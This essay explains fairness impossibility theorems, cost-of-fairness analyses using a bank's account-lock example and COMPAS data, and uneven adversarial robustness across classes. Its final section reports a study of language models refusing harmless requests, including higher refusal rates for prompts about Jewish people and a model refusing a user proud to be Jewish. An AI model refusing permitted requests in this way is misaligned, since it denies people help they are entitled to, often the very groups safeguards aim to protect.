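For scores, any two of the three families conflict when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof for each pair. The proofs are easy to follow using the base rates of 20% and 10%.

Suppose a score satisfies independence and separation. Choose any threshold. By separation, the same share T of takeovers reaches it in both regions, and so does the same share F of innocent sessions. The share of all sessions that reach it is

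pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F).

Independence requires this total to be the same for p = 20% and p = 10%, which is possible only if T = F. Since this holds at every threshold, takeovers and innocent sessions have identical score distributions, so the score cannot help distinguish them.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a yes-or-no decision that satisfies separation also satisfies independence exactly when the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. They illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants, where 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of 2,000 young workers would repay on time.

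| | Preselected, experienced / young | Good payers preselected | Bad payers preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on everything | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal error rates only | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal selection, unequal errors | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 25.6% |

The bank could produce the first row by drawing lots. Bargh and colleagues, at a research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, are concerned about audits that check only selection rates, as a Dutch framework for assessing discrimination recommends. Such an audit would pass the last row and fail the second, but would not measure errors in either case.

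Now suppose a score satisfies independence and sufficiency. Sufficiency means that sessions with score s have the same share of takeovers, f(s), in both regions. The average of f(s) over all sessions in a region is that region's base rate. Independence means that both regions have the same mix of scores, so they must also have the same average, which contradicts the base rates of 20% and 10%. Even a perfect score can't satisfy both requirements, because it violates independence.

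Finally, suppose a score satisfies separation and sufficiency. Replace each score s with f(s), which makes it calibrated. Let m₁ be the average score of takeovers and m₀ the average score of innocent sessions. By separation, both averages are the same in A and B. Because a calibrated score averages out to the base rate,

0.20 = 0.20m₁ + 0.80m₀ in A, and

0.10 = 0.10m₁ + 0.90m₀ in B.

Subtracting one line from the other gives 0.10 = 0.10(m₁ − m₀), so m₁ − m₀ = 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, both requirements can hold only if the score is perfect, with every takeover scoring 1 and every innocent session scoring 0.

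This last proof uses only averages, so the conflict arises even under a weaker requirement than separation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) study this requirement in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They call it balance for the positive and negative classes: people with the same outcome must have the same average score in each group. They prove that scores can meet both balance conditions and be calibrated within groups only if perfect prediction is possible or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions, but such scores are useless. The account system's scores are calibrated but fail both balance conditions. Takeovers have an average score of 0.606 in A and 0.497 in B, and innocent sessions average 0.099 in A and 0.056 in B.

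The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk unaided faces the same conflict. COMPAS qualified for neither exception, because its predictions were far from perfect and the two groups' re-arrest rates differ by 13 percentage points in the version of the Broward County data that Smola and Smola use. Northpointe therefore could not have satisfied both sides. But the theorem doesn't show that the gap in false positives had to be as large as 1.9 to 1, or that arrests are a good record of crime.

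### An identity for the total

Designers also need to know how large the violations must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for any score that is calibrated overall, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A | takeover) − P(A | innocent)].

Miscalibration is the difference between the regions in the share of sessions with a takeover at a given score. Imbalance is the difference between the regions in the average score of sessions with the same outcome. Each difference gets more weight when it affects many sessions and when both regions are well represented among them. The mean squared error is the average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise.

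For the account system, the mean squared error is 0.06456. Region A accounts for 66.7% of takeovers and 47.1% of innocent sessions, a difference of 0.19608. The total is therefore 0.06456 × 0.19608 = 0.01266. The miscalibration terms are zero because calibration holds within each region, so imbalance has to make up the whole amount. The weights are 0.0333 for takeovers and 0.2118 for innocent sessions, which gives

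0.0333 × 0.1092 + 0.2118 × 0.0426 = 0.0036 + 0.0090 = 0.0127.

Innocent sessions contribute most of the total, although their gap is smaller, because there are so many of them.

The identity makes sense if we think of region and takeover as correlated. Takeovers in A make up 10% of all sessions, but they would make up only 7.5% if region and takeover were independent, so the covariance is 0.025. The scores explain about 49% of the variance in outcomes, which leaves 51% of the covariance, or 0.0127, unexplained. This remainder shrinks as prediction improves, but whatever is left has to appear as a difference between regions among sessions with the same score or among sessions with the same outcome.

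Some alternative scores show how the total changes.

| Score | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's scores | 0.0646 | 0 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 |
| Better data split the 0.50 band evenly into 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.0551 | 0 | 0.0108 | 0.0108 |
| Every session scores 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| Every session scores its region's base rate | 0.1250 | 0 | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |

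The second row shows what happens if the company finds new information that separates likely takeovers from unlikely ones among the sessions that now score 0.50. The total falls by 15%, with no loss of calibration. In the third row, the company achieves perfect balance by treating everyone alike, but the total nearly doubles and is all miscalibration. The last row is the crude score that resembles redlining, and the identity shows its large imbalance.

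Converting scores into locks also discards information. Elzayn and Goldin's version for yes-or-no decisions gives a total of 0.0142 for the locks. Unequal error rates contribute 0.0124, and differences in the share of takeovers among sessions left open contribute 0.0018.

### Why the total can be zero in an unfair system

The terms in the identity can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose two other regions, C and D, each have 200 takeovers among 1,000 sessions. In C, the system gives 250 sessions a score of 0.80 and the rest zero. In D, it has worse information, so it gives 400 sessions a score of 0.50 and the rest zero. All the scores are calibrated. With a threshold of 0.50, the system catches every takeover in both regions, but it locks 6.25% of innocent sessions in C and 25% in D.

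The total is zero because the base rates are equal. Takeovers score 0.30 higher in C, innocent sessions score 0.075 higher in D, and these differences cancel after weighting. Yet D is worse off on both counts, since its takeovers look less suspicious and its innocent sessions look more suspicious. Elzayn and Goldin say that offsetting does not make such differences acceptable. They suggest that a regulator could limit the largest difference, or the sum of absolute differences, and use the identity only to work out what is possible.

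The sign also shows only which region gets higher scores, and whether a high score is bad depends on the case. A defendant is better off with a low COMPAS score whether or not they go on to reoffend. Among account holders, a high score protects theft victims but inconveniences everyone else. A and B's two imbalances therefore add up in the identity, even though one favours A's theft victims and the other harms its innocent customers.

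### What happened when researchers corrected models for fairness

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four datasets, including the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. They trained their own models on these records to predict re-arrest within two years, left race out of the inputs, and recalibrated the predictions. As they gave four kinds of model more information, errors and total unfairness both fell, very nearly as the identity predicts. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that its quantities can be estimated from ordinary samples.

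Their experiment with fairness corrections is more informative. They applied methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and also trained a model with a penalty for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and often increased total unfairness because predictions got worse. Increasing the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and total unfairness.

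Penalizing imbalance only among people who were re-arrested also reduced the imbalance among everyone else on some datasets. On the COMPAS data, however, the imbalance among everyone else changed sign, so the disadvantage passed from one group to the other. A company should therefore measure the other criteria again after correcting one. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness around, at least in the identity's net terms. That may still be worthwhile, for example if a wrongful lock does far more harm than a slightly miscalibrated score.

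### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few requirements demand. Kleinberg and colleagues do prove an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. But "nearly" can leave a lot of room. For calibrated scores, Smola and Smola derive an equation that gives the size of the unavoidable imbalance. With m₁ and m₀ measured in A, it reads

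(p_A − p_B) × (1 − m₁ + m₀) = p_B × (gap among takeovers) + (1 − p_B) × (gap among innocent sessions).

For the account system, the left side is 0.10 × (1 − 0.606 + 0.0985) = 0.049. Calibrated scores must therefore have an average imbalance of about 0.05, weighted by B's mix of outcomes. This required imbalance can never exceed the difference in base rates, and it shrinks as prediction improves. If a regulator tolerated gaps of 0.05 in average scores, the theorem would not rule out the company meeting all three conditions. Elzayn and Goldin report that Bell and colleagues (2023) studied this in practice and found that several criteria can be met together if small violations are allowed, especially with accurate models.

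Decisions can differ greatly between groups even when average scores differ little, as the account system's false positive rates show. Smola and Smola prove that the gap in selection rates plus the larger gap in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In A this product is 0.10 × 0.719, or about 7 percentage points. The system's actual gaps are 15 points in lock rates and 16.5 in true positive rates, 31.5 in total. The theorem therefore explains only about 7 of the 31.5 points. The rest depends on the company's scores and choice of threshold, though closing that gap might still reduce accuracy.

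The conflict between calibration and equal error rates also weakens if the company applies the two criteria at different stages. According to the Communications of the ACM survey, Reich and Vijaykumar show that a score can be calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. The company could also defer some cases to a person. The system could then satisfy every criterion on the remaining cases if these had equal base rates, but the theorem would still apply to the system and the person together.

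The conflict need not arise when outcomes can take more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example, restated here in money. Suppose thefts are spread evenly between €0 and €1,000, and the system can detect only whether a theft exceeds €500. It predicts €250 for small thefts and €750 for large ones. Region A has 90% of the large thefts and 10% of the small ones, but within each size group, amounts are distributed the same way in both regions. Each prediction is then right on average in both regions, so calibration holds. Victims who lose the same amount always get the same prediction, so balance holds too, even though the predictions are imperfect and the average theft is €700 in A and €300 in B.

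The example depends on a prediction that jumps by €500 as the theft passes €500. Most predictions vary less than the outcome does. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if predictions never change faster than the outcome and A's share of thefts steadily rises or falls with the amount. Greater accuracy is also a less dependable remedy here, because a more accurate prediction of amounts can increase the total unfairness.

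### Why no list of criteria is long enough

Smola and Smola prove that a company can never certify a system as fair by checking statistical criteria, however many it checks, if fairness means that no such criterion finds a difference.

In their framework a criterion is a function c of a person's data X, and two groups satisfy it if its average is the same in both:

E[c(X) | A] = E[c(X) | B].

Suppose half of A's logins happen at 10:00 and half at 14:00, while all of B's happen at noon. A check on the average time finds no difference, but a check on how far logins are from noon does. More generally, the theorem shows that if the groups' data have different distributions and pass every check on a finite list, there is another check that they fail.

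The proof is geometric. Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions and draw an arrow from one point to the other. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and the groups satisfy it if the arrow is at right angles to that direction. If two groups satisfy every criterion on a list but still differ, the arrow's own direction is a criterion they violate, so it isn't on the list. Adding it doesn't solve the problem, because for any longer list, some groups satisfy every criterion on it and still differ. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

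Checking more criteria does help, though. Smola and Smola measured how much of the squared difference between two groups remained after the groups were made equal on the most informative criteria. On the COMPAS data, about 10% remained after two criteria. To reach that level, census-based income data needed 12 criteria for men and women, and 30 for white and non-white Californians. Checks on simple averages were less thorough, since a statistical test could still distinguish the groups on all three datasets after the researchers matched the average of every input.

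But a difference in data is not necessarily unfair. The criteria in the theorem's basic form don't have to involve anything the system does. If customers in A have older phones than customers in B, the groups violate the criterion "equal average phone age" whether the company locks everyone, no one or only thieves. Smola and Smola found that the clearest difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data was most closely related to age. A difference in age isn't unfair treatment, though it might lead to it. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision.

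American law on disparate impact makes a similar distinction. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high school diploma for promotion and so excluded most Black employees. The Supreme Court found the rule discriminatory because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the same disparity would have been legal.

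If the company cares only about how its locks relate to takeovers, a short list is enough. A region's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine every other statistic in its four-cell table, so two regions that match on these three match on all of them. Likewise, the system uses only four scores, so checking how often three of them occur is enough to certify independence. The theorem applies when data can take infinitely many values and the goal is to show that two groups are alike in every respect, which few fairness requirements need. It is still a good reason to distrust a supplier who calls a product fair because it passed twenty tests, since somebody has to justify the choice of tests.

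### Is calibration the only criterion that fairness requires?

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe can't be settled mathematically, and philosophers and lawyers have taken both sides. Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of these criteria that bears on fairness. According to the Communications of the ACM survey, he considers an algorithm that makes the best possible predictions from the available information, uninfluenced by group membership. Such an algorithm can have unequal error rates even when base rates are equal. Hedden thinks it treats nobody unfairly, and concludes that equal error rates can't be necessary for fairness.

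Regions C and D are a case of this kind. The system gives every session the score that the evidence supports, regardless of region. It locks four times as many innocent customers in D only because it has weaker evidence there. Hedden's argument works well against the claim that unequal errors prove an algorithm is prejudiced, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the company, which chose what evidence to collect. If the company had spent its research budget mainly on customers in C, innocent customers in D could reasonably complain that this choice made them more likely to be locked. Nathan Srebro, one of the researchers who proposed equalized odds, makes a similar point about people "paying the price for the uncertainty" of an algorithm.

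Deborah Hellman defends using error rates to measure fairness, arguing that calibrated scores help a decision-maker judge what to believe about a case, while fairness concerns what they do about it. She would compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because it can indicate how the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. The account system wrongly locks 85 sessions and misses 35 takeovers in A, a ratio of 2.4. In B it makes 34 mistakes of each kind, a ratio of 1. The company therefore seems more willing to inconvenience innocent people in A.

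In fact, the company applies the same threshold to everyone, and the ratios differ because region A has more ambiguous sessions. So a difference in Hellman's ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the company values the two regions differently. Her distinction between belief and action still holds despite this objection, because Northpointe's defence was about what a score means, and a defendant goes to jail because of what a judge does with the score.

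### Should the threshold follow the costs?

Corbett-Davies and Goel would base their single threshold on the costs and benefits of each decision instead of any of the three families. If a missed takeover costs c_miss and a wrongful lock costs c_lock, locking a session with risk s does less expected harm when s × c_miss exceeds (1 − s) × c_lock, or

s > c_lock / (c_lock + c_miss).

With the harm ratings used earlier, 100 for a missed takeover and 10 for a wrongful lock, the threshold would be 10/110, or about 0.09. The company's threshold of 0.50 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. That judgment affects far more customers than a small change in calibration would, but checking the fairness criteria would not have revealed it.

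Error rates, by contrast, can change even if the system treats everyone the same way as before. If thieves launched thousands of crude attacks on B that all scored 0.90, B's true positive rate would rise, but earlier victims there would be no better protected.

The argument assumes that the harm from each kind of error is known and is the same for everyone. If many people in A have no other bank account, a wrongful lock does them more harm, and the same reasoning would justify a higher threshold for A. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that one threshold isn't always best. In lending, for example, different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But such standards can be illegal. Green notes that a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would in many cases violate American law against disparate treatment. Someone also has to decide how much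 weight each harm gets, and a company that rated wrongful locks as nearly harmless could justify locking out almost anyone.

### Changing the decision

Green thinks that all these replies accept too much. A perfectly accurate risk score would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, but using it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has created conditions in Black communities that lead to more crime. He argues that the conflict is troubling because a disadvantaged group has a higher rate of the predicted event and the decision punishes people for it. He would therefore change what happens before and after the prediction.

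Before the prediction, a government can reduce the difference in base rates, for instance by improving access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime. After the prediction, courts can respond to high risk with support instead of detention. Green cites American support programmes that improved defendants' lives and reduced reoffending. Green also cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no observed increase in reoffending.

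Green recognises that this doesn't refute the theorems. A score that predicts who needs help will still be miscalibrated or unbalanced if needs differ between groups, but being wrongly offered help is much less serious than being wrongly jailed. Others would stop using predictions for some decisions. Bernard Harcourt, for example, argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do.

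Green's proposals are harder to carry out than changing a threshold. They require political agreement, and a private company may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to address social inequality. His method is still useful for smaller problems. If thieves target A because a phone company there lets them hijack customers' numbers, the account company could press the phone company to prevent this. If the base rate in A then fell to 10%, the criteria would no longer conflict. In the meantime, the account company could replace some locks with a quick identity check. The check should happen in its app, because a thief who had hijacked a customer's number would receive any code sent by text message. Innocent customers in A would still face more checks than those in B, but each would spend a minute on a check instead of a weekend without money.

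## Weighing fairness against safety

Meeting a fairness requirement can cause a company to do more harm. To measure the extra harm, the company compares the harm done by the least harmful policy that meets the requirement with the harm done by the least harmful policy overall.

### Three ways to lock accounts

Suppose the company replaces its earlier ratings and now counts a missed takeover as 4 units of harm and a wrongful lock as 1. Locking a session with risk s prevents 4s units of harm on average and causes 1 − s units, so the net saving is

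4s − (1 − s) = 5s − 1.

Locking a session therefore reduces net harm when s is above 0.2, which matches the earlier threshold formula, c_lock / (c_lock + c_miss) = 1/5. Each lock reduces net harm by 3.5 units at a score of 0.90 and 1.5 units at 0.50, but increases it by 0.5 units at 0.10 and 0.9 at 0.02. The company should lock the sessions scored 0.50 and 0.90 and leave the rest open. The system already does this, because no session scores between 0.10 and 0.50. Its 69 missed takeovers and 119 wrongful locks add up to 395 units of harm, compared with 1,200 if all 300 takeovers went ahead without the system.

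This policy catches 82.5% of takeovers in A but only 66% in B. If a regulator required equal true positive rates, the company could raise B's rate by also locking 165 of the 200 sessions there that score 0.10, which would have to be chosen at random because their scores are identical. Or it could lower A's rate by releasing 66 of the 150 sessions there that score 0.50.

| Policy | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Missed takeovers | Wrongful locks | Total harm |
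|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 82.5% / 66% | 10.6% / 3.8% | 69 | 119 | 395 |
| Catch more in B | 82.5% / 82.5% | 10.6% / 20.3% | 52.5 | 267.5 | 477.5 |
| Catch less in A | 66% / 66% | 6.5% / 3.8% | 102 | 86 | 494 |

Catching more in B adds 165 × 0.5 = 82.5 units of harm, and catching less in A adds 66 × 1.5 = 99. Both totals had to be above 395, because the single threshold gives the lowest total possible with these scores. But if safety means stopping thieves, equality can raise or lower safety, depending on how the company reaches it. Catching more in B stops 16.5 more takeovers on average but causes 148.5 more wrongful locks, while catching less in A lets 33 more thieves through.

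Catching less in A also narrows the original gap in how often innocent customers face a lock. Catching more in B reverses the gap, making an innocent customer there almost twice as likely to face a lock as one in A.

Which of the two policies does less harm depends on the harm ratings. If a missed takeover were rated less harmful than about 3.7 wrongful locks, catching less in A would do less total harm than catching more in B. If it were rated more harmful than 9 wrongful locks, catching more in B would reduce harm below the present policy's level, and the company should lock the sessions scored 0.10 in both regions anyway.

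The increase also depends on which rate the regulator wants to equalise. The company could equalise false positive rates by locking 68 of B's sessions scored 0.10, which would add only about 34 units. But this would lock out about 62 more innocent customers in B without helping customers in A.

### Pretrial release in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied this approach to pretrial detention in American courts. They define the value of a policy as

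E[Y × d − c × d],

where d is 1 if the court detains the defendant, Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detention, measured in crimes prevented. A court that maximises this value detains everyone whose risk is above c. The account example has the same form, because dividing 5s − 1 by 5 gives s − 0.2, so c is 0.2.

Under each of three fairness constraints, the best policy provably still uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each group. The least obvious case is equal false positive rates. If a policy locks some sessions scored 0.10 while leaving others in the same region open at 0.50, the company can improve it with a swap. Releasing ten sessions at 0.10 frees nine innocent customers and misses one takeover. The company can then lock 18 sessions at 0.50, which catches nine takeovers and locks out nine innocent customers, so the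 false positive rate stays the same. The best policy leaves no such swap to make, so it must use a single threshold within each region.

To estimate how much safety is lost to fairness constraints in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute. They trained their own risk model on every available feature except race, and it predicted violent re-arrest within two years slightly better than COMPAS did. Every policy they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits, fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

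| Constraint | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with a similar number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that a court concerned only with public safety would have released the person. Using one threshold for everyone is also troubling, because the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

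Because every policy detains 30% of people, a fairness constraint can only replace riskier detainees with less risky ones, so it was practically bound to raise crime. The informative result is the size of the increases. The account company would see the same effect if it had to keep its total at 350 locks. To equalise true positive rates, it would have to move about 47 locks from A to B, and missed takeovers would rise from 69 to about 88. It could not catch more in B while keeping every lock in A, because that would take 165 extra locks. A fixed detention rate does let the researchers state the loss of safety in crimes, without deciding how many days in jail are as bad as one assault.

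Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves raise most of the objections to their measure of safety. They count arrests rather than crimes, but they think this distorts the results less for violent crime, because the racial mix of those arrested is in line with victims' reports. They also treat every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, although jailing a child's only carer presumably does more harm than jailing someone without children. They leave out long-term effects on communities.

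Two further problems affect how to read the 9%. Pretrial detention prevents only crimes that someone would commit before the trial, but the study counts re-arrests over two years. Its measure of public safety also excludes the safety of people in jail. A court that cared about the safety of both groups could still use the method, but it would need to assign a weight to each.

The safety of a single threshold also depends on how good the risk scores are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the official detains anyone whose score is 30% or more. He scores Black defendants individually, at 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant the average of 20%. As with redlining, the scores are calibrated, yet he releases every white defendant, including the dangerous ones. This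 policy is bad for fairness and for safety, and better scores would improve both.

They suggest three ways to reduce the conflict while keeping one threshold: collect better data, detain fewer people of every race, or make mistakes less harmful, for instance by supervising risky defendants in the community. The account company's quick identity check would make mistakes less harmful. If a needless check did 0.25 units of harm to an innocent customer instead of 1, the best threshold would fall to about 0.06, so the company would check every session scored 0.10 or higher. Total harm would drop to 227 units, and the gap in true positive rates would narrow from 16.5 points to 9, if the check stops thieves as dependably as a lock. The gap between innocent customers in A and B would widen, with 39% facing a check in A and 24% in B.

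### When one group is harder to judge

Some groups are harder to judge than others, whatever threshold the company uses. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a lower limit on overall harm in such cases. The result concerns the average harm per person in each group rather than error rates, and holds for any kind of harm that can't be negative.

Let p be the harder group's share of the population, h its average harm, and q the ratio of everyone else's average harm to h. Equality means q = 1. The overall average is

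a = p × h + (1 − p) × q × h.

If q is at most 1, replacing p × h by p × q × h can only make the right side smaller, which leaves a ≥ q × h. If q is greater than 1, dropping the first term leaves a ≥ (1 − p) × q × h. The harder group's harm h can never fall below some minimum m, the harm that remains under the best possible decisions. So

a ≥ q × m if q ≤ 1, and a ≥ (1 − p) × q × m if q > 1.

With the company's present scores, A is the harder region. Its 35 missed takeovers and 85 wrongful locks cause 225 units of harm per 1,000 sessions, compared with 170 in B, and no policy based on these scores can lower A's total. If the regulator required equal average harm in both regions, the lowest achievable harm for the whole system would be 0.225 units per session, or 450 units in total instead of 395. The company could comply by locking 110 of B's sessions scored 0.10, which would add 55 units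 of harm in B without helping anyone in A.

A little tolerance makes the requirement much easier to meet. Than's derivation gives up some precision for simplicity. Keeping the whole first equation gives a ≥ m × (p + (1 − p) × q). If the regulator accepted a ratio of 0.8, this more precise limit would be 405 units, only 10 above the present total.

Than concludes that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair", a stronger claim than the inequality supports. If both groups have the same minimum harm, equality adds no harm. If the minimums differ, the only added harm is what it takes to raise the easier group's harm to the harder group's minimum. Than acknowledges that the size of the effect in real applications remains an open question.

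The derivation also holds for a restricted set of models, with m as the lowest harm that any model in the set achieves for the harder group. The minimum depends on what the company knows, too. If new evidence separated the 75 thieves from the 75 innocent customers among A's sessions that scored 0.50, A's harm would fall from 225 to 150 units. B would then be the harder region, and the company could reduce the gap without hurting anyone.

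Than also considers tasks on which perfect decisions are possible but the developer has only n training examples. If part of the population consists of at least 2n kinds of case, each with its own unpredictable right answer, the developer has seen at most half of these kinds and can only guess at the others. The system therefore gets at least a quarter of the cases in that part wrong on average. This proves that errors in that part of the population are unavoidable. It does not prove Than's conclusion that learning from limited data creates inequality, because the system could still achieve equality by making the same number of avoidable mistakes elsewhere, though this would be undesirable.

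### Protection against manipulated inputs

Safety measures can themselves be unfair if they protect some groups less than others. Adversarial training is a well-studied example. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. To prevent this, developers search for the most damaging small change to each training example and train the model on the result:

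minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer for the altered image, y is the correct answer and L is the penalty for a mistake.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that this protection is very uneven across classes. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs divided equally among ten classes, so a shortage of data for some classes can't explain the result.

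| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Normal images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training added the most errors on normal images for cats, 23.5 per hundred, and protected cats the least against attack. Measured by ratio, however, cars fared slightly worse on normal images, since their errors slightly more than tripled while errors for cats roughly tripled. Under attack, cats benefited less than cars by either measure. Adversarial training prevented about two thirds of the errors on cars but only a sixth of those on cats.

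Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes whose examples form clouds of points, one compact and one spread out. The spread-out class is harder to recognise, so a model trained in the ordinary way already makes more mistakes on it. Training the model to resist attacks is like moving the two clouds closer together. The best boundary between them then shifts towards the spread-out class, and the model mistakes even more of that class's examples for the compact one.

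Uneven resistance to attacks wrongs nobody when the classes are cats and dogs, but it would matter if they were traffic signs, or if face recognition resisted attacks well for one ethnic group and badly for another. An attacker who knew which group was least protected would also have a reason to target it.

Researchers have reduced the gap with only a small loss in average accuracy. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to badly served classes and trained them against larger changes. Errors on the worst class under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, while average errors on normal images rose from 15.5% to 17%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that grows with the spread of losses between classes. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, this method raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class from 18.8% to 32.3%, while average accuracy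 fell from 47.0% to 46.6%. Accuracy on normal images fell from 83.8% to 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, accuracy on the worst class rose only from 1% to 2%.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) lists newer training remedies, including one by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that adjusts the margins between classes. The paper also introduces an audit for existing models. For each class, the audit calculates an average lower limit on how much an attacker must change an image to alter the model's answer. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 models trained on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the images. Two of five models for ImageNet, a much larger collection, gave at least one class essentially no guaranteed protection.

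Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to be less equal, but this depends on how one measures inequality. They subtract the worst class's score from the best class's, and that difference can grow simply because all the scores are higher. By their Gini coefficient, a relative measure that economists use for incomes, more robust models tend to be more equal. The coefficient is between 0.10 and 0.15 for the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores, and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five with the lowest. The weakest class is also better protected in the top five, which probably matters more to a group at risk of attack than its distance from the best-protected group.

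### When equal error rates make attacks easier

Conversely, a fairness constraint can weaken a system's resistance to attack. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, study a simple model in which each case is a number. The two groups follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the right curve is K times as wide as the left. The system assigns cases below a boundary to the left group and cases above it to the right.

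If K = 2, the boundary with the fewest errors is at about 0.24. It misclassifies 11% of the left group and 35% of the right, or 23% on average. To equalise the two error rates, the designer must move the boundary to −0.33, where both are 25%. But about 29% more cases then lie within any very small distance of the boundary, so an attacker who can make only tiny changes will succeed more often. Adversarial training would move the boundary to the right, where cases are sparser, and Xu and colleagues found that this same shift hurts the harder class.

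The theory covers only this simple case, in which the groups are also the classes the system has to tell apart. Tran and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on photographs of faces, clothes and everyday objects, and penalised differences in error rates between groups. Stronger penalties left examples closer to the boundary on average, and attacks changed the fairer models' correct answers more often, by up to 9%. Some of this added vulnerability is avoidable. Ordinary training penalises a badly misclassified example very heavily, so a few extreme examples can move the boundary a long way. When Tran and colleagues capped the penalty for any one example, the fair models became less vulnerable.

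The account company should therefore repeat its attack tests after changing a threshold for fairness.

### Who gets refused by language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusing a harmless request is like a wrongful lock, and answering a harmful one is like a missed takeover. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures both mistakes in 21 models with freely available weights, using over 7 million responses to prompts from four public test sets. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also classified every response, including their own, as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The following results come from OR-Bench, a set of requests that mostly sound dangerous but are harmless.

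| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Gives unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates were practically uncorrelated. This means that some models distinguish harmless from harmful requests much better than others. Qwen-2.5-7B makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than Llama-3-8B, so a large share of Llama's refusals prevents no harm. Making any one model stricter would still lead it to refuse more harmless requests, just as the account company can't lower its threshold without locking out more innocent people.

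If a test set contains more hateful prompts about one social group, a model will refuse more prompts about that group even if it treats all groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of harmless and hateful prompts. This changed the rates by up to 2.16 percentage points.

Refusal rates still differed widely between groups. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minorities, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, declined to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Safeguards against hate speech can therefore cause a model to refuse harmless messages from the people they are meant to protect.

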